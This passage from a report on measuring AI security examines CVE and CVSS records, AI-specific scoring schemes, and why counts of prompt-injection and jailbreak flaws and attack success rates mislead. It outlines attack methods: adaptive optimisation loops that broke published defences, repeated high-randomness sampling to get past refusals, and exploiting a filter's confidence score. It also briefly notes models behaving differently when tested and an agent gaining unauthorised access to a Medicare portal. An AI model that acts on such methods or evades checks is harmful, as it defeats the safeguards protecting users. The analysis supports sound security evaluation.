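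The severity scores also differ. Microsoft gave the flaw 9.3, while NIST's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5 (GCVE, 2025). They agreed on how easy the attack was and that the loss of confidentiality was serious. But Microsoft judged that the damage extended beyond the flawed component and that an attacker could alter some data, and NIST disagreed on both points. In the CVSS formula, the first judgement alone raises the score from 7.5 to 8.6, and the second raises it to 9.3. Both judgements on the first point seem defensible, because Copilot and the mailbox it reads can be seen as two components or as one product.

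Neither score shows how often the attack worked. CVSS records only whether an attack needs unusual conditions, so an injection that succeeds every time could easily get the same score as one that succeeds once in 50 attempts. The basic score also leaves out how many people use Copilot and what it can access in a particular company. Customers can adjust the score for their own circumstances, but many won't have the information or time to do so.

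The record also has no good way to show that the danger has largely passed. If an analyst includes the official fix and the lack of a proven exploit, Microsoft's score of 9.3 falls only to 8.1. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) separately estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. In November 2026, it gave EchoLeak 7.2%, higher than about 94% of the flaws it rates, although Microsoft had fixed the service for everyone more than a year earlier. EPSS may be useful for deciding which of a company's own programs to patch first, but a Copilot customer can't act on this estimate.

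By contrast, GitLab's CVE-2024-3303, another prompt injection, has a conventional record. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists three ranges of affected versions and where each ends, because many customers run GitLab on their own servers and must install the fix themselves.

### Catalogues and scores made for AI

MITRE's ATLAS, a public knowledge base of attacks on AI, records the techniques attackers use and examples of their use, which avoids the problem of naming products. This makes it good for planning tests, but a buyer can't use it to find out which products are vulnerable. It also can't include every threat. Foundjem and colleagues took 26 threats from real incidents in ATLAS and found others in research papers and elsewhere that it didn't cover, including ways to copy commercial models through their public interfaces.

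OWASP is developing the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) to rate severity. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current version to 19 March. *OWASP AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS)* explains that the system starts from CVSS 4.0 and adds factors such as how independently an agent acts and which tools it can use. The same flaw can therefore score higher in an agent that sends email than in one that only drafts it, which corrects a weakness of the basic CVSS score. The founding members include people from NIST, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, but this doesn't show that those organisations use the scores.

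Anthropic's proposed scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. IT Brief New Zealand reports that it runs from CJS-0 to CJS-4 and has four criteria: how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of task it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. Anthropic began developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners.

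Two of these criteria depend on the world outside the model, so a jailbreak's severity can change even if the model doesn't. Severity falls if a free model can do the same task next year, because the jailbreak then adds less, and it rises as soon as someone posts the technique online. This is realistic, but it means a score needs a date. Resilient Cyber, whose writer is a founding member of AIVSS, adds that a scale run by the companies whose models it rates would have a credibility problem.

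Other projects try to improve reporting. After a workshop in 2024, Longpre and colleagues (2025) called for standard reports of AI flaws, company disclosure programmes that cover more than conventional security, and a way to send reports to every affected company. FLARE-AI, a new open-source website, grew out of that work. Anyone can fill in a form, which the site turns into a machine-readable report and can send to developers, government agencies or incident databases. The site also connects to the reporting system of CERT/CC, a team at Carnegie Mellon that has long coordinated the disclosure of software flaws. CERT/CC can review a report, contact the affected companies and issue CVE numbers.

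| Scheme | What an entry records | Status in 2026 | Do independent scorers agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | An attack technique or a case | Established public resource | It gives no severity score |
| AIVSS | Severity of a flaw, mainly in AI agents | Version 0.8 | Apparently untested |
| Anthropic's jailbreak scale | Severity of one jailbreak | Proposal open to comment | Apparently untested |
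| FLARE-AI | A report of a flaw or incident | New, with no usage figures published | It collects reports and doesn't rate them |

A score can't rank risks reliably if it depends on who assigns it. In 2023, Wunder and colleagues found that people who use CVSS in their work rated common types of flaw inconsistently. In a follow-up with 59 of them, 68% gave different severity ratings to flaws they had already rated. AIVSS adds judgements about autonomy and tool use to the CVSS inputs, so it could easily produce more disagreement unless its definitions are much clearer.

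Even if everyone agreed on how severe a flaw was, its severity score wouldn't measure its risk. Resilient Cyber reports that CISA no longer bases repair deadlines for US government agencies on CVSS scores. It now uses a decision procedure with factors that include whether attackers are exploiting a flaw and whether they can automate the attack.

### Does learned behaviour need its own process?

NVIDIA argues that CVE numbers should be assigned to applications and the software that runs models, not to the models themselves. Any model can be tricked or can reveal some of its training data, so assigning a CVE to each one would only restate that known attacks exist. NVIDIA compares this with attacks that reach a database through an insecure website, where the database works as designed and the website is at fault. NVIDIA accepts one possible exception, which is a model that someone has deliberately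 poisoned with a backdoor. Users can identify that particular file and replace it, much as they would replace a faulty program.

Others take a similar view. The CVE programme's AI working group, which was drafting advice on when to assign CVE numbers, believed most issues arise in applications of models (CVE Board minutes, 2025). CERT/CC now considers many challenges it first met with internet-connected devices common to new networked systems, including AI. The underlying argument, as Piao and colleagues describe it, is that a command that leaks private data exploits a vulnerability, whether it targets a database or a language model.

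Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee argue in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that machine learning needs its own disclosure process, because the existing one was built for security vulnerabilities and leaves people to improvise reports of other harmful behaviour. They propose that producers describe in more detail what a model is for, that the range of reportable flaws be allowed to grow as people find new uses, and that an independent panel settle disputes. The panel would address a weakness of the present system, in which a company can reject a report by declaring the behaviour normal.

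The comparison with databases only partly supports NVIDIA's case, because a language model can't keep commands and data apart as a database can. The developer of an email assistant can and should limit what the assistant is allowed to do, but can't fix the tendency that makes five different models follow the same hidden instruction. If each affected application gets its own CVE, there may be no record that the vulnerabilities share a cause, and the model developers who could reduce the problem at its source may never see the reports.

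A separate process would also have drawbacks. If every objectionable answer counts as a flaw, reviewers could receive far more reports than they can handle. They would also have to judge whether answers are fair, accurate and polite, which has little to do with security.

The two approaches can probably coexist. CVE works well for EchoLeak and for Amazon's approval step, where a product didn't do what its maker had promised and the maker could fix it. A technique that works on many models needs another kind of record that lists the model versions tested, the number of attempts and successes, and the harm the technique would cause in a given use. CERT/CC could then link that record to any CVE numbers for affected products.

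### Why the totals mislead

The number of AI vulnerabilities depends on which ones analysts include. Fluency Security's *State of AI Vulnerability 2025* (2025) counted 13 confirmed AI-related CVEs so far that year, including three prompt injections, compared with four in 2024. TensorFlow, a popular machine learning framework, has had hundreds of CVEs alone, so Fluency must have used a much narrower definition than one that covers every flaw in AI software. Foundjem and colleagues studied machine learning projects more broadly and found that the most common problems were conventional ones, such as poor input checks and memory errors. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used AI agents to sort the CVEs of 2021 to 2025 into three groups: unrelated to AI, in the AI supply chain, and involving attacks on models. A total that combines the last two groups mixes problems that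 need quite different fixes.

Even with a fixed definition, the count depends on how hard people search. Suppose each researcher who examines a product has a 2% chance of finding any particular flaw, and the researchers work independently. The expected number of flaws found is

**flaws found = flaws present × (1 − 0.98ⁿ)**

where n is the number of researchers. If product A has 200 flaws and ten researchers examine it, they find about 37. If product B has only 40 flaws but 100 researchers examine it, they find about 35. The two products look equally secure, although A has five times as many flaws.

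If 100 researchers had examined product A instead, they would have found about 173 flaws. The published count would be nearly five times as high, but if the developer fixed all of them, only 27 flaws would remain instead of 163. A product's count can therefore rise while its security improves greatly.

The number of recorded AI vulnerabilities can be low even when many exist. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) reports only one known CVE for a flaw in a machine learning model as of September 2022, which involved copying an email company's spam filter to evade it. By then, researchers had been publishing attacks on models for almost a decade. It also reports a concern among workshop participants that the attention AI vulnerabilities attract gives companies strong reasons not to disclose them, and that companies may prefer not to look for them. A company that excludes jailbreaks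 from its reporting programme will also have few jailbreaks on record.

Incentives can also raise the count. Piao and colleagues found 33 reward programmes with public prices for AI flaws. Nine companies paid more for AI flaws than for most conventional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. A company that doubles its reward may well receive more reports the following month, even if its product hasn't changed.

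AI tools now make it much less work to search all kinds of software for flaws. At a forum held by the CVE Program (2026) in July, some participants described at least a tenfold increase in reports. Many were duplicates or false alarms, and some AI-written reports exaggerated severity. Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security argued that the CVE catalogue is growing partly because more organisations are finding and recording flaws, and that only a small fraction of those flaws need urgent action. His point applies to AI products too, but the growth still matters because attackers can use the same AI tools to find unrepaired flaws.

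A vendor could make its count of flaws easier to interpret by publishing how much testing produced it. Twelve flaws found in 20 hours suggest that many more remain. If the team instead found those twelve over 2,000 hours, with none in the last 1,500, it would probably find few more with the same methods, though another team might quickly find one.

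## What does an attack success rate measure?

A count of flaws doesn't show how hard anyone searched for them. An attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, so it accounts for the number of attempts, but it can still vary widely between testers. The email assistant's rate on doctored invoices was 2%, but another competent tester could easily get 0.2% or 20% from the same assistant, and all three figures could be correct.

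### Five choices behind one number

To produce an attack success rate, a tester has to choose a set of goals, an attack method, a system configuration, a judge that decides which attempts succeeded, and a rule for combining the results.

| Choice | In the test with doctored invoices | Another choice that could change the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | Make the assistant send the client list to a stranger | Make it send a stranger a harmless greeting |
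| Attack method | 500 wordings written in advance | Wordings revised after every failure |
| Configuration | The current model, with permission to send mail | The same model behind a filter |
| Judge | A program checks whether the list was sent | A language model reads the assistant's reply |
| Combining rule | Share of all attempts that succeed | Share of goals reached at least once |

A large public competition run by the security company Gray Swan shows the effect of these choices. In the competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 464 participants attacked 13 models with prompt injections. In each of 41 scenarios, the agent had an ordinary task, such as checking for urgent emails, and the participant had a harmful goal, such as making the agent mark a contract deadline as read. In most scenarios, a program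 checked what the agent did, and a language model checked that the agent's final reply gave no sign of the attack.

The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across all models, 8,648 of 271,588 attempts succeeded, or 3.2%. But participants saw the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging, and they submitted only 67,634. Counting only those, the rate is 12.8%. The 3.2% figure counts every unsubmitted attempt as a failure, which is probably right in most cases but not all.

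The concealment rule also lowers the rate. If an agent sends a patient's file to a stranger and then mentions it in its reply, the competition usually counts the attack as a failure, even though a hospital would consider it a data breach.

### What the rate is an estimate of

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often compare attack success rates that don't measure the same thing. The paper treats a rate as an estimate of an underlying probability, just as the survival rate in a drug trial estimates the rate for all future patients. For a jailbreak test, that probability depends on the criteria s for success, the distribution D of goals that attackers might have, and the conditions C, which include the attacker's knowledge, resources and number of tries.

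**α = the probability that an attack under conditions C meets criteria s, for a goal drawn at random from D**

The measured rate is evidence about α. A comparison between two rates is sound if it meets two requirements. The two values of α must be worth comparing, which the researchers call conceptual coherence, and each rate must be a valid measurement of its α.

Chouldechova and colleagues found that well-known jailbreak studies compare attack success rates that measure different things. This is like comparing a new drug that 65% of patients survive on for two years with an old one that 40% survive on for three. Enrolling more patients would make both percentages more precise, but it wouldn't show which drug is better.

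Changing the attacks changes α even if the model stays the same. In the competition, 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single "very strong" attack from a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against the same model 4.7% of the time, about nine times as often. The scenarios may have differed too, but much of the gap probably comes from the attackers. The competition counted every failed attempt, including those by beginners, while the benchmark used attacks already known to be strong.

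Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to a single exchange, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. Real attackers rarely know that much. But a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results, so an average over everyone's attempts can't be an upper bound on what the best of them could do.

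The success rate depends just as much on which goals the testers choose. CAISI, the US government's AI centre, calls this kind of prompt injection agent hijacking. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025, gives an average success rate of 57% for five goals, which range from sending a harmless email to stealing a user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. Attacks succeeded far more often for some goals than for others, and stealing files was among the harder goals. Adding ten more harmless emails to the list could have raised the average considerably without any change in the agent.

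Some goals don't belong in a test because the model is allowed to help with them, and counting its answers as successful attacks makes it look less secure than it is. Chu and colleagues compiled 160 "harmful" questions for a large comparison of jailbreaks and concluded that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were especially weak on political activities, with attack success rates above 80%. When Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten political questions with OpenAI's policy, they found that answering would clearly break the rules for only one, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. Many asked whether the model could do something but didn't request that it do so. Another category included a request for tips on using adult dating apps.

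### How repeated attempts change the rate

Suppose a tester has 1,000 goals and tries each one once on each of two assistants. Every try against Assistant A has a 1% chance of succeeding, whatever the goal. Against Assistant B, tries always succeed for ten of the goals and never for the other 990. Both assistants will have an attack success rate of about 1%.

If the tester makes 100 independent tries at each goal, the chance that A gives in at least once is

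**1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%**

An attacker still achieves 1% of goals against B. The two assistants score the same on a test with one try per goal, although an attacker who can keep trying would achieve 63 times as many goals against A.

This can make an attack method look much better than it is. In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 89% for their new jailbreak method and 31% for an established one, GCG. For GCG, which adds a computed string of characters to the request, they generated one response per request. For their own method, they left the request unchanged and varied the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. They tried 49 settings with eight responses each, 392 per request, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising response. If each response has just a 1% chance of success, there is a 98% chance that at least one of 392 will succeed.

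Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment on two versions of Meta's Llama 2 chat model to separate the effect of the settings from the effect of repetition. They used the same 100 requests and 49 settings, but collected 49 responses for each request at each setting. For the model with 13 billion weights, a single response succeeded about 20% of the time at almost every setting, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose as the settings became more random.

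More randomness made the model behave less like assistant B and more like assistant A. Many requests became less likely to succeed on a given try, while others went from practically no chance to a small one. The average success rate for a single response therefore stayed about the same, but over 49 tries, far more requests succeed at least once when many have a small chance than when a few have a large one.

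The researchers then tested how often an attacker could succeed without a jailbreak method. They sent the 160 questions from Chu's study, unaltered, to the Llama 2 model with seven billion weights and sampled 50 responses to each, with randomness set very high. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the questions. The best of the 17 jailbreak methods in Chu's study had reached 88% on that model with a similar number of tries, and most had stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% is weak evidence that the best method works better than repeating the unaltered question. But a new method that can't clearly beat such repetition probably adds nothing, and Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers make this comparison.

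Current models seem to fall between A and B. The Decoder reports success rates against Claude Opus 4.5 of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after 100. If every scenario had the same 4.7% chance and the attempts were independent, the rates would be 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The reported rates are lower, so the model must resist attacks much better in some scenarios than in others. CAISI saw the same pattern when it repeated its attacks 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, but it would have reached nearly 100% if every attack had a 57% chance of success on each attempt.

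Whether the accounting office should care more about one attempt or 100 depends on the attacker. A criminal can send the office 100 different emails at almost no cost, though somebody may notice them. A criminal who tampers with a web page that the assistant reads only once gets one attempt.

### When the judge is wrong

A judge can miss successful attacks or flag failed ones. Suppose the true success rate is 2%, and the judge catches 90% of successes and wrongly flags 5% of failures. In 1,000 attempts, there are 20 successes, of which the judge flags 18. It also flags 49 of the 980 failures. The tester therefore reports 67 successes, a rate of 6.7%. In general,

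**reported rate = (share of successes caught × true rate) + (share of failures flagged × (1 − true rate))**

About three-quarters of the reported successes are mistakes. If the developer then halves the true success rate from 2% to 1%, the reported rate falls only to about 5.9%, which understates the improvement.

A tester who knows the judge's error rates can reverse the formula and recover the 2%. But when attacks rarely succeed, the correction is very sensitive to small errors in those rates. A reported 6.7% corresponds to a true rate of about 0.8% if the judge flags 6% of failures, and about 3.1% if it flags 4%. Having a person check the 67 flagged attempts is often easier, though this won't find the two successes that the judge missed.

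Repeated attempts make a false alarm much more likely. Suppose a goal is impossible to achieve, the judge wrongly marks 5% of failed attempts as successes, and its errors are independent. After 100 attempts, the chance of at least one false success is 99.4%. If a test counts a goal as reached after one marked success, it would report an attack success rate near 100% across many such goals, even though no attack worked.

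A comparison between models can be unfair even when the same judge scores all of them, because the judge may make different mistakes on each. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models have the same true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the time for both. If the judge tends to count failed attacks as successes on one model and miss successful attacks on the other, the reported rates can be 60% and 46%.

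This happened when Andriushchenko and colleagues used two judges to score the same jailbreak on real models. A set of fixed rules gave it a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which suggests that Haiku was safer. A judge based on ChatGPT gave it 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet, which suggests that Sonnet was safer.

Judging whether an attack succeeded is easier when it aims at an action, because a program can check whether the assistant sent the email or deleted the file. This gives agent tests an advantage over jailbreak tests, where somebody has to decide whether a text is harmful enough to count as a success. The program can still miss harm that its author didn't think to check for.

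### No successes in 300 attempts

A tester who makes 300 attempts and gets no successes can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most about 1%, but not that it is zero. If the rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. When no attempts succeed, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent. In July 2026, Anthropic published a system card (a developer's report on tests of a new model) for Claude Opus 5. In one test, attackers had ten attempts in each of 129 scenarios where the model used a web browser. With the strongest safeguards on, none of the 1,290 attempts succeeded, which suggests an upper limit of about 0.23% on the success rate. But ten attacks in the same scenario are likely to fail for the same reason. Counting each scenario once gives a more cautious limit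 of 2.3% on the share of scenarios in which ten such attempts would succeed.

Both limits apply only to attacks drawn in the same way as those in the test. If the tester took 300 attacks from a public list, the result does not apply to an attack that somebody writes next month after studying the product. Certified robustness can cover such attacks, but only under narrow conditions.

### Attackers who adapt

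Developers have often tested defences against fixed lists of old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences with methods adapted to each. Most of the original evaluations had found attack success rates near zero.

Each adaptive attack runs in a loop in which the attacker proposes some inputs, scores how close each came to succeeding, and uses the promising ones to make the next batch. The researchers automated this loop in three ways. One method followed gradients, one trained a language model to write better attacks by rewarding its successes, and one used a language model to suggest changes to the best attacks. The researchers also held an online competition with more than 500 participants.

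| Defence | What it does | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the trusted text, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised against known jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 100% of the cases tested |
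| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Filter suspicious text with a separate model | Over 90% |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text with a separate model | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a text distracts a model from a secret task | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

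On a fixed set of attacks, the attack success rate for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had been as low as 1%, and MetaSecAlign's developers had reported 2%. A buyer who relied on these figures would have expected nearly complete protection. But the fixed attacks were ones that people already knew about, not a random sample of what an attacker might do, and some of the defences had been trained on similar attacks.

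Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all, not how hard it would be, so the high rates don't mean that an ordinary criminal would succeed 95% of the time. Their attackers had plenty of computing power, and those attacking filters could use the filter's own confidence score to tell whether they were getting closer, which a stranger emailing the accounting office couldn't do. The researchers accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attacks. They also tested each defence differently, so the table can't show which one is best.

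On a selected set of cases, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded in every case. The comparison isn't even, because several hundred people competing for a prize are a larger effort than one program. But it shows that a system with a low attack success rate against an automated attacker can still have many undiscovered weaknesses.

CAISI got a similar result with a single model. Its 2025 tests used an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which resisted known hijacking attacks much better than the previous version. The strongest known attack succeeded 11% of the time. A team from the US and UK institutes then wrote new attacks specifically for the updated model, and the best of them succeeded 81% of the time. The team developed these attacks on some of the office tasks and measured the success rate on others, so the attacks weren't simply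 tuned to the tasks used to score them. The attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and messaging environments that the team hadn't used to develop them.

The updated model was better against old attacks, and 11% was an accurate success rate for those attacks, but not for a determined attacker. The model is long out of date, but the same problem arises whenever a developer improves a model and repeats last year's test.

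### Rates and attempt budgets in 2026

More recent reports often state how many attempts the attacker had. The table gives Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 5 with extended thinking, which lets the model reason before it acts. The middle columns show results without additional safeguards.

| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success | The same with safeguards |
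|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Using a computer's screen and mouse | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Using a web browser | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The first two rows have almost the same rate per attempt, but the successes are distributed differently. In the coding test, about 45 successes were spread over a third of the scenarios. In the screen-and-mouse test, all of the roughly 15 successes came from one scenario, where the attack worked about 8% of the time. The model resembled assistant A in one setting and assistant B in the other, which the rate per attempt alone would not have shown.

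The coding test may also understate the risk. In it, Anthropic attacked Opus 5 with Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan that had learned from attacking earlier models. An attacker trained on Opus 5 itself might do better. Anthropic points out that the test favours the attacker in other ways, because real criminals don't know the exact scenario in advance and risk being detected each time they try.

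An attack success rate in one setting doesn't reliably predict the rate in another. Against Claude Mythos 5, 0.45% of attempts succeeded in the coding test, compared with 29.7% in the browser test without safeguards. No single number therefore describes the model's resistance to prompt injection, though the attackers and scenarios also differed, so these results don't prove that browsing is 66 times as dangerous. VentureBeat reports an even wider gap for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts. In a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards.

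The newest figures come from the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which Gray Swan launched in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and controls the conclusions, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations less often*. The tests are therefore more independent than a developer's own system card, though Gray Swan also works with several of the developers it rates.

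People can easily leave out the number of attempts when they repeat such figures. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the same 2.3% as an attack success rate without mentioning the 15 attacks. A reader could take it for the chance that a single attack works. If it were, and the attacks were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed about 29% of the time.

Even two rates with the same budget may not be comparable. In Anthropic's system card, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time on a benchmark from early 2026. This is slightly lower than Argon's 2.3%, but the attacks may have been different. Anthropic warns of a related problem in its own comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The benchmark's attacks came from a competition in which participants had attacked Gemini 3.1 Pro, so some were already known to work on it.

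An attack success rate depends partly on which model the attacks were developed against. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that attacks that beat the more robust models often worked on weaker ones too, while attacks developed on weaker models were less likely to work on robust ones. A tester who tries attacks from a weak model on a robust one will therefore tend to get a low rate, and may learn little about how the robust model would hold up against attacks designed for it.

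### What fixed tests are good for

A developer can reuse an old attack to check whether last week's update made the email assistant more vulnerable. If the developer sends the same 500 invoices to both versions, with the same settings and the same reliable judge, most of the choices that make rates hard to compare no longer distort the comparison. The earlier rise from 10 successes to 35, for example, is too large to attribute to chance. It is good evidence that the update weakened the assistant against attacks of this kind, though it doesn't show how often a real criminal would succeed.

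Small changes in the attack success rate need more careful interpretation. In one of Anthropic's tests of Opus 5 without extended thinking, adding safeguards seemed to raise it from 0.39% to 0.43%. The difference was one extra success in 2,800 attempts, which Anthropic rightly treats as noise.

A fixed test also becomes less informative over time. Developers may train on its attacks, deliberately or by accident, which improves the score more than it improves security. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) states that the company's latest models have already saturated commonly used robustness tests, so those tests can no longer distinguish a good model from a better one. OpenAI trained an automated attacker, GPT-Red, to find new weaknesses. It also uses GPT-Red to make its models more robust, so a low success rate for GPT-Red against those models would be weaker evidence of security than a low rate for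 an attacker that hadn't been used this way.

Keeping the attacks secret slows this process. Dziemian and colleagues built a benchmark from 2,679 successful attacks but published only 95, none of which worked on any closed model. They offer to run the full benchmark on request. They planned to repeat the competition regularly with new scenarios and models, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. New scenarios keep the test relevant but make progress harder to track, because a higher success rate in August than in April could come from better attackers, scenarios that are harder to defend or weaker models. Organisers could reduce this problem by including one unchanged model in every round.

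Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so even a well-designed one may not predict how they behave in use.

None of these problems affects a test meant to show that a weakness exists. Chouldechova and colleagues exclude such work from their criticism because a tester who uses an attack as an "existence proof" isn't estimating a rate. If the email assistant sends the client list to a stranger once, and the tester confirms it, the developer knows that the assistant can do this. That holds whether the attack took one attempt or 10,000, and even if the other goals tested were badly chosen. The developer can remove the assistant's permission to send attachments before working out the rate.

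## Can tests and incident records yield a probability and a cost?

Even a perfectly measured attack success rate is only one of the three factors in the formula for expected yearly loss.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) works through the missing steps for a medium-sized chatbot platform. About 1,000 daily users each send about ten queries a day, for a total of roughly 3.65 million a year. The paper combines this volume with other factors to calculate an expected yearly liability, but only to illustrate the method.

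The platform can count its queries but not the attacks among them, so query volume doesn't help much in estimating security risk. If ten of the 3.65 million queries a year are attacks and 2% succeed, the platform should expect one success every five years. If 10,000 are attacks, it should expect 200 a year. A CVE record doesn't show how often attackers exploit a flaw either. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) notes that existing methods of quantifying cyber risk haven't been adapted to threats such as prompt injection.

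Attackers also choose their targets, so the average number of attempts per organization may not match what any organization faces. If 1,000 accounting offices face 100,000 attempts a year, the average is 100 each. But if attackers target only the 50 offices that run payrolls for large companies, those offices face 2,000 attempts each and the rest face none.

Attackers may also respond to a defence. Suppose a new filter cuts the success rate of malicious emails at one office from 2% to 1%. If attackers carry on as before, the expected loss halves. But they might send twice as many emails, which cancels the benefit, or move on to an office without a filter, which reduces the first office's loss by more than half. The test result is the same in all three cases.

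### What counts as one event?

The EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, show that the probability depends on how the event is defined. They give the example of a 40% chance of rain, which could mean that it rains at some point on 40% of such days, or that it will rain for about 40% of the day, in which case some rain is almost certain.

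Suppose an AI assistant has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm in any one interaction and handles 10 million interactions a year. If the interactions are independent, the chance of at least one harmful event is

**1 − 0.999999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%**

If 1,000 firms share those interactions equally, the same assistant has three quite different probabilities of harm.

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
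| A particular interaction causes harm | 0.0001% |
| A particular firm suffers harm during the year | 1% |
| At least one firm suffers harm during the year | 99.995% |

All three figures are correct. A provider that wants to avoid strict rules would prefer the first. Gasiola and colleagues call this kind of choice "risk hacking" and recommend asking for estimates under several definitions.

The last figure depends heavily on harmful events being independent, which is doubtful when attackers copy each other. Suppose instead that each year there is a 1% chance that someone discovers a trick that works in one interaction out of 10,000. The average chance of harm per interaction is still one in a million, and the expected number of harmful events is still ten a year. But in 99 years out of 100 nothing happens, and in the remaining year there are about 1,000 events.

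Rare events are another problem because the developer may never have seen one. Suppose a developer reviews a million interactions and finds no harm. Based only on the observed frequency, the estimated rate of harm is zero. A Bayesian estimate starts from an assumption about the rate and updates it with the data. If the developer starts by treating every possible rate as equally likely, the estimate is about one in a million. A cautious developer might instead use the upper 95% limit, which is about three in a million. At these rates, the expected number of harmful events in the next 10 million interactions would be zero, about 10 or about 30.

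Gasiola and colleagues warn that the first method gives providers a reason to collect little data. A developer who reviewed only 1,000 interactions would also get an estimate of zero, but the upper limit would be about 0.3%, a thousand times higher than after a million interactions. A regulator who used upper limits would therefore reward developers for reviewing more interactions.

### What incident databases count

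Records of past incidents might supply the missing base rate, which is how often attacks succeed in a defined population over a defined period. Two of the main collections are the AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), both draw on news articles and lack activity logs and details of the systems involved. An analyst therefore often can't tell from an entry whether an attacker caused the harm. Piao and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database also covers harms such as discrimination and misinformation, so its total isn't a count of attacks.

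*Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study from November, compares 1,901 AI incidents with the risks that companies disclose to US investors. It links OpenAI to more incidents than any company in its sample except Alphabet. OpenAI has a huge number of users and gets a lot of press coverage, so this doesn't show that its products are less safe. A product with 100 incidents in a billion uses has a tenth the incident rate of one with ten incidents in 10 million uses. The incident databases don't record the number of uses, so nobody can calculate a rate from them.

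The study couldn't observe costs either. If a company's disclosures don't mention an incident, the incident may have cost the company nothing, or the company may have chosen not to disclose the cost.

Even the number of incidents is uncertain. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examines 1,331 incidents involving children, states that its figures count reported incidents rather than distinct failures. One product can cause many incidents, and databases may list related events separately.

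Many more incidents never reach a database. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters that an incident has to pass:

- someone can detect the harm
- someone recognises it as an AI failure
- a record of it survives
- the record reaches someone who reports it
- the database picks up the report
- the report fits the database's definition of an incident

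If each filter let through half the incidents, the database would contain one in 64, or 100 out of 6,400. If better monitoring doubled the share that people detected, the database would contain 200, and a reader could mistake this for a doubling of attacks. Some incidents are also more likely than others to pass the filters. A dramatic failure of a consumer chatbot in English has a good chance of being recorded, while a quiet leak from an accounting office probably doesn't.

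Some incidents become public months after they happen. An OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026, but the public learned of it only in September, so a count made in August would have missed it. Recent months can therefore look safer than earlier ones only because some of their incidents have not yet been reported.

Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that reporting to these databases is voluntary. Compulsory reporting would help when people are unwilling to report an incident, but a company can't report an attack it hasn't noticed.

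### What a breach survey can show

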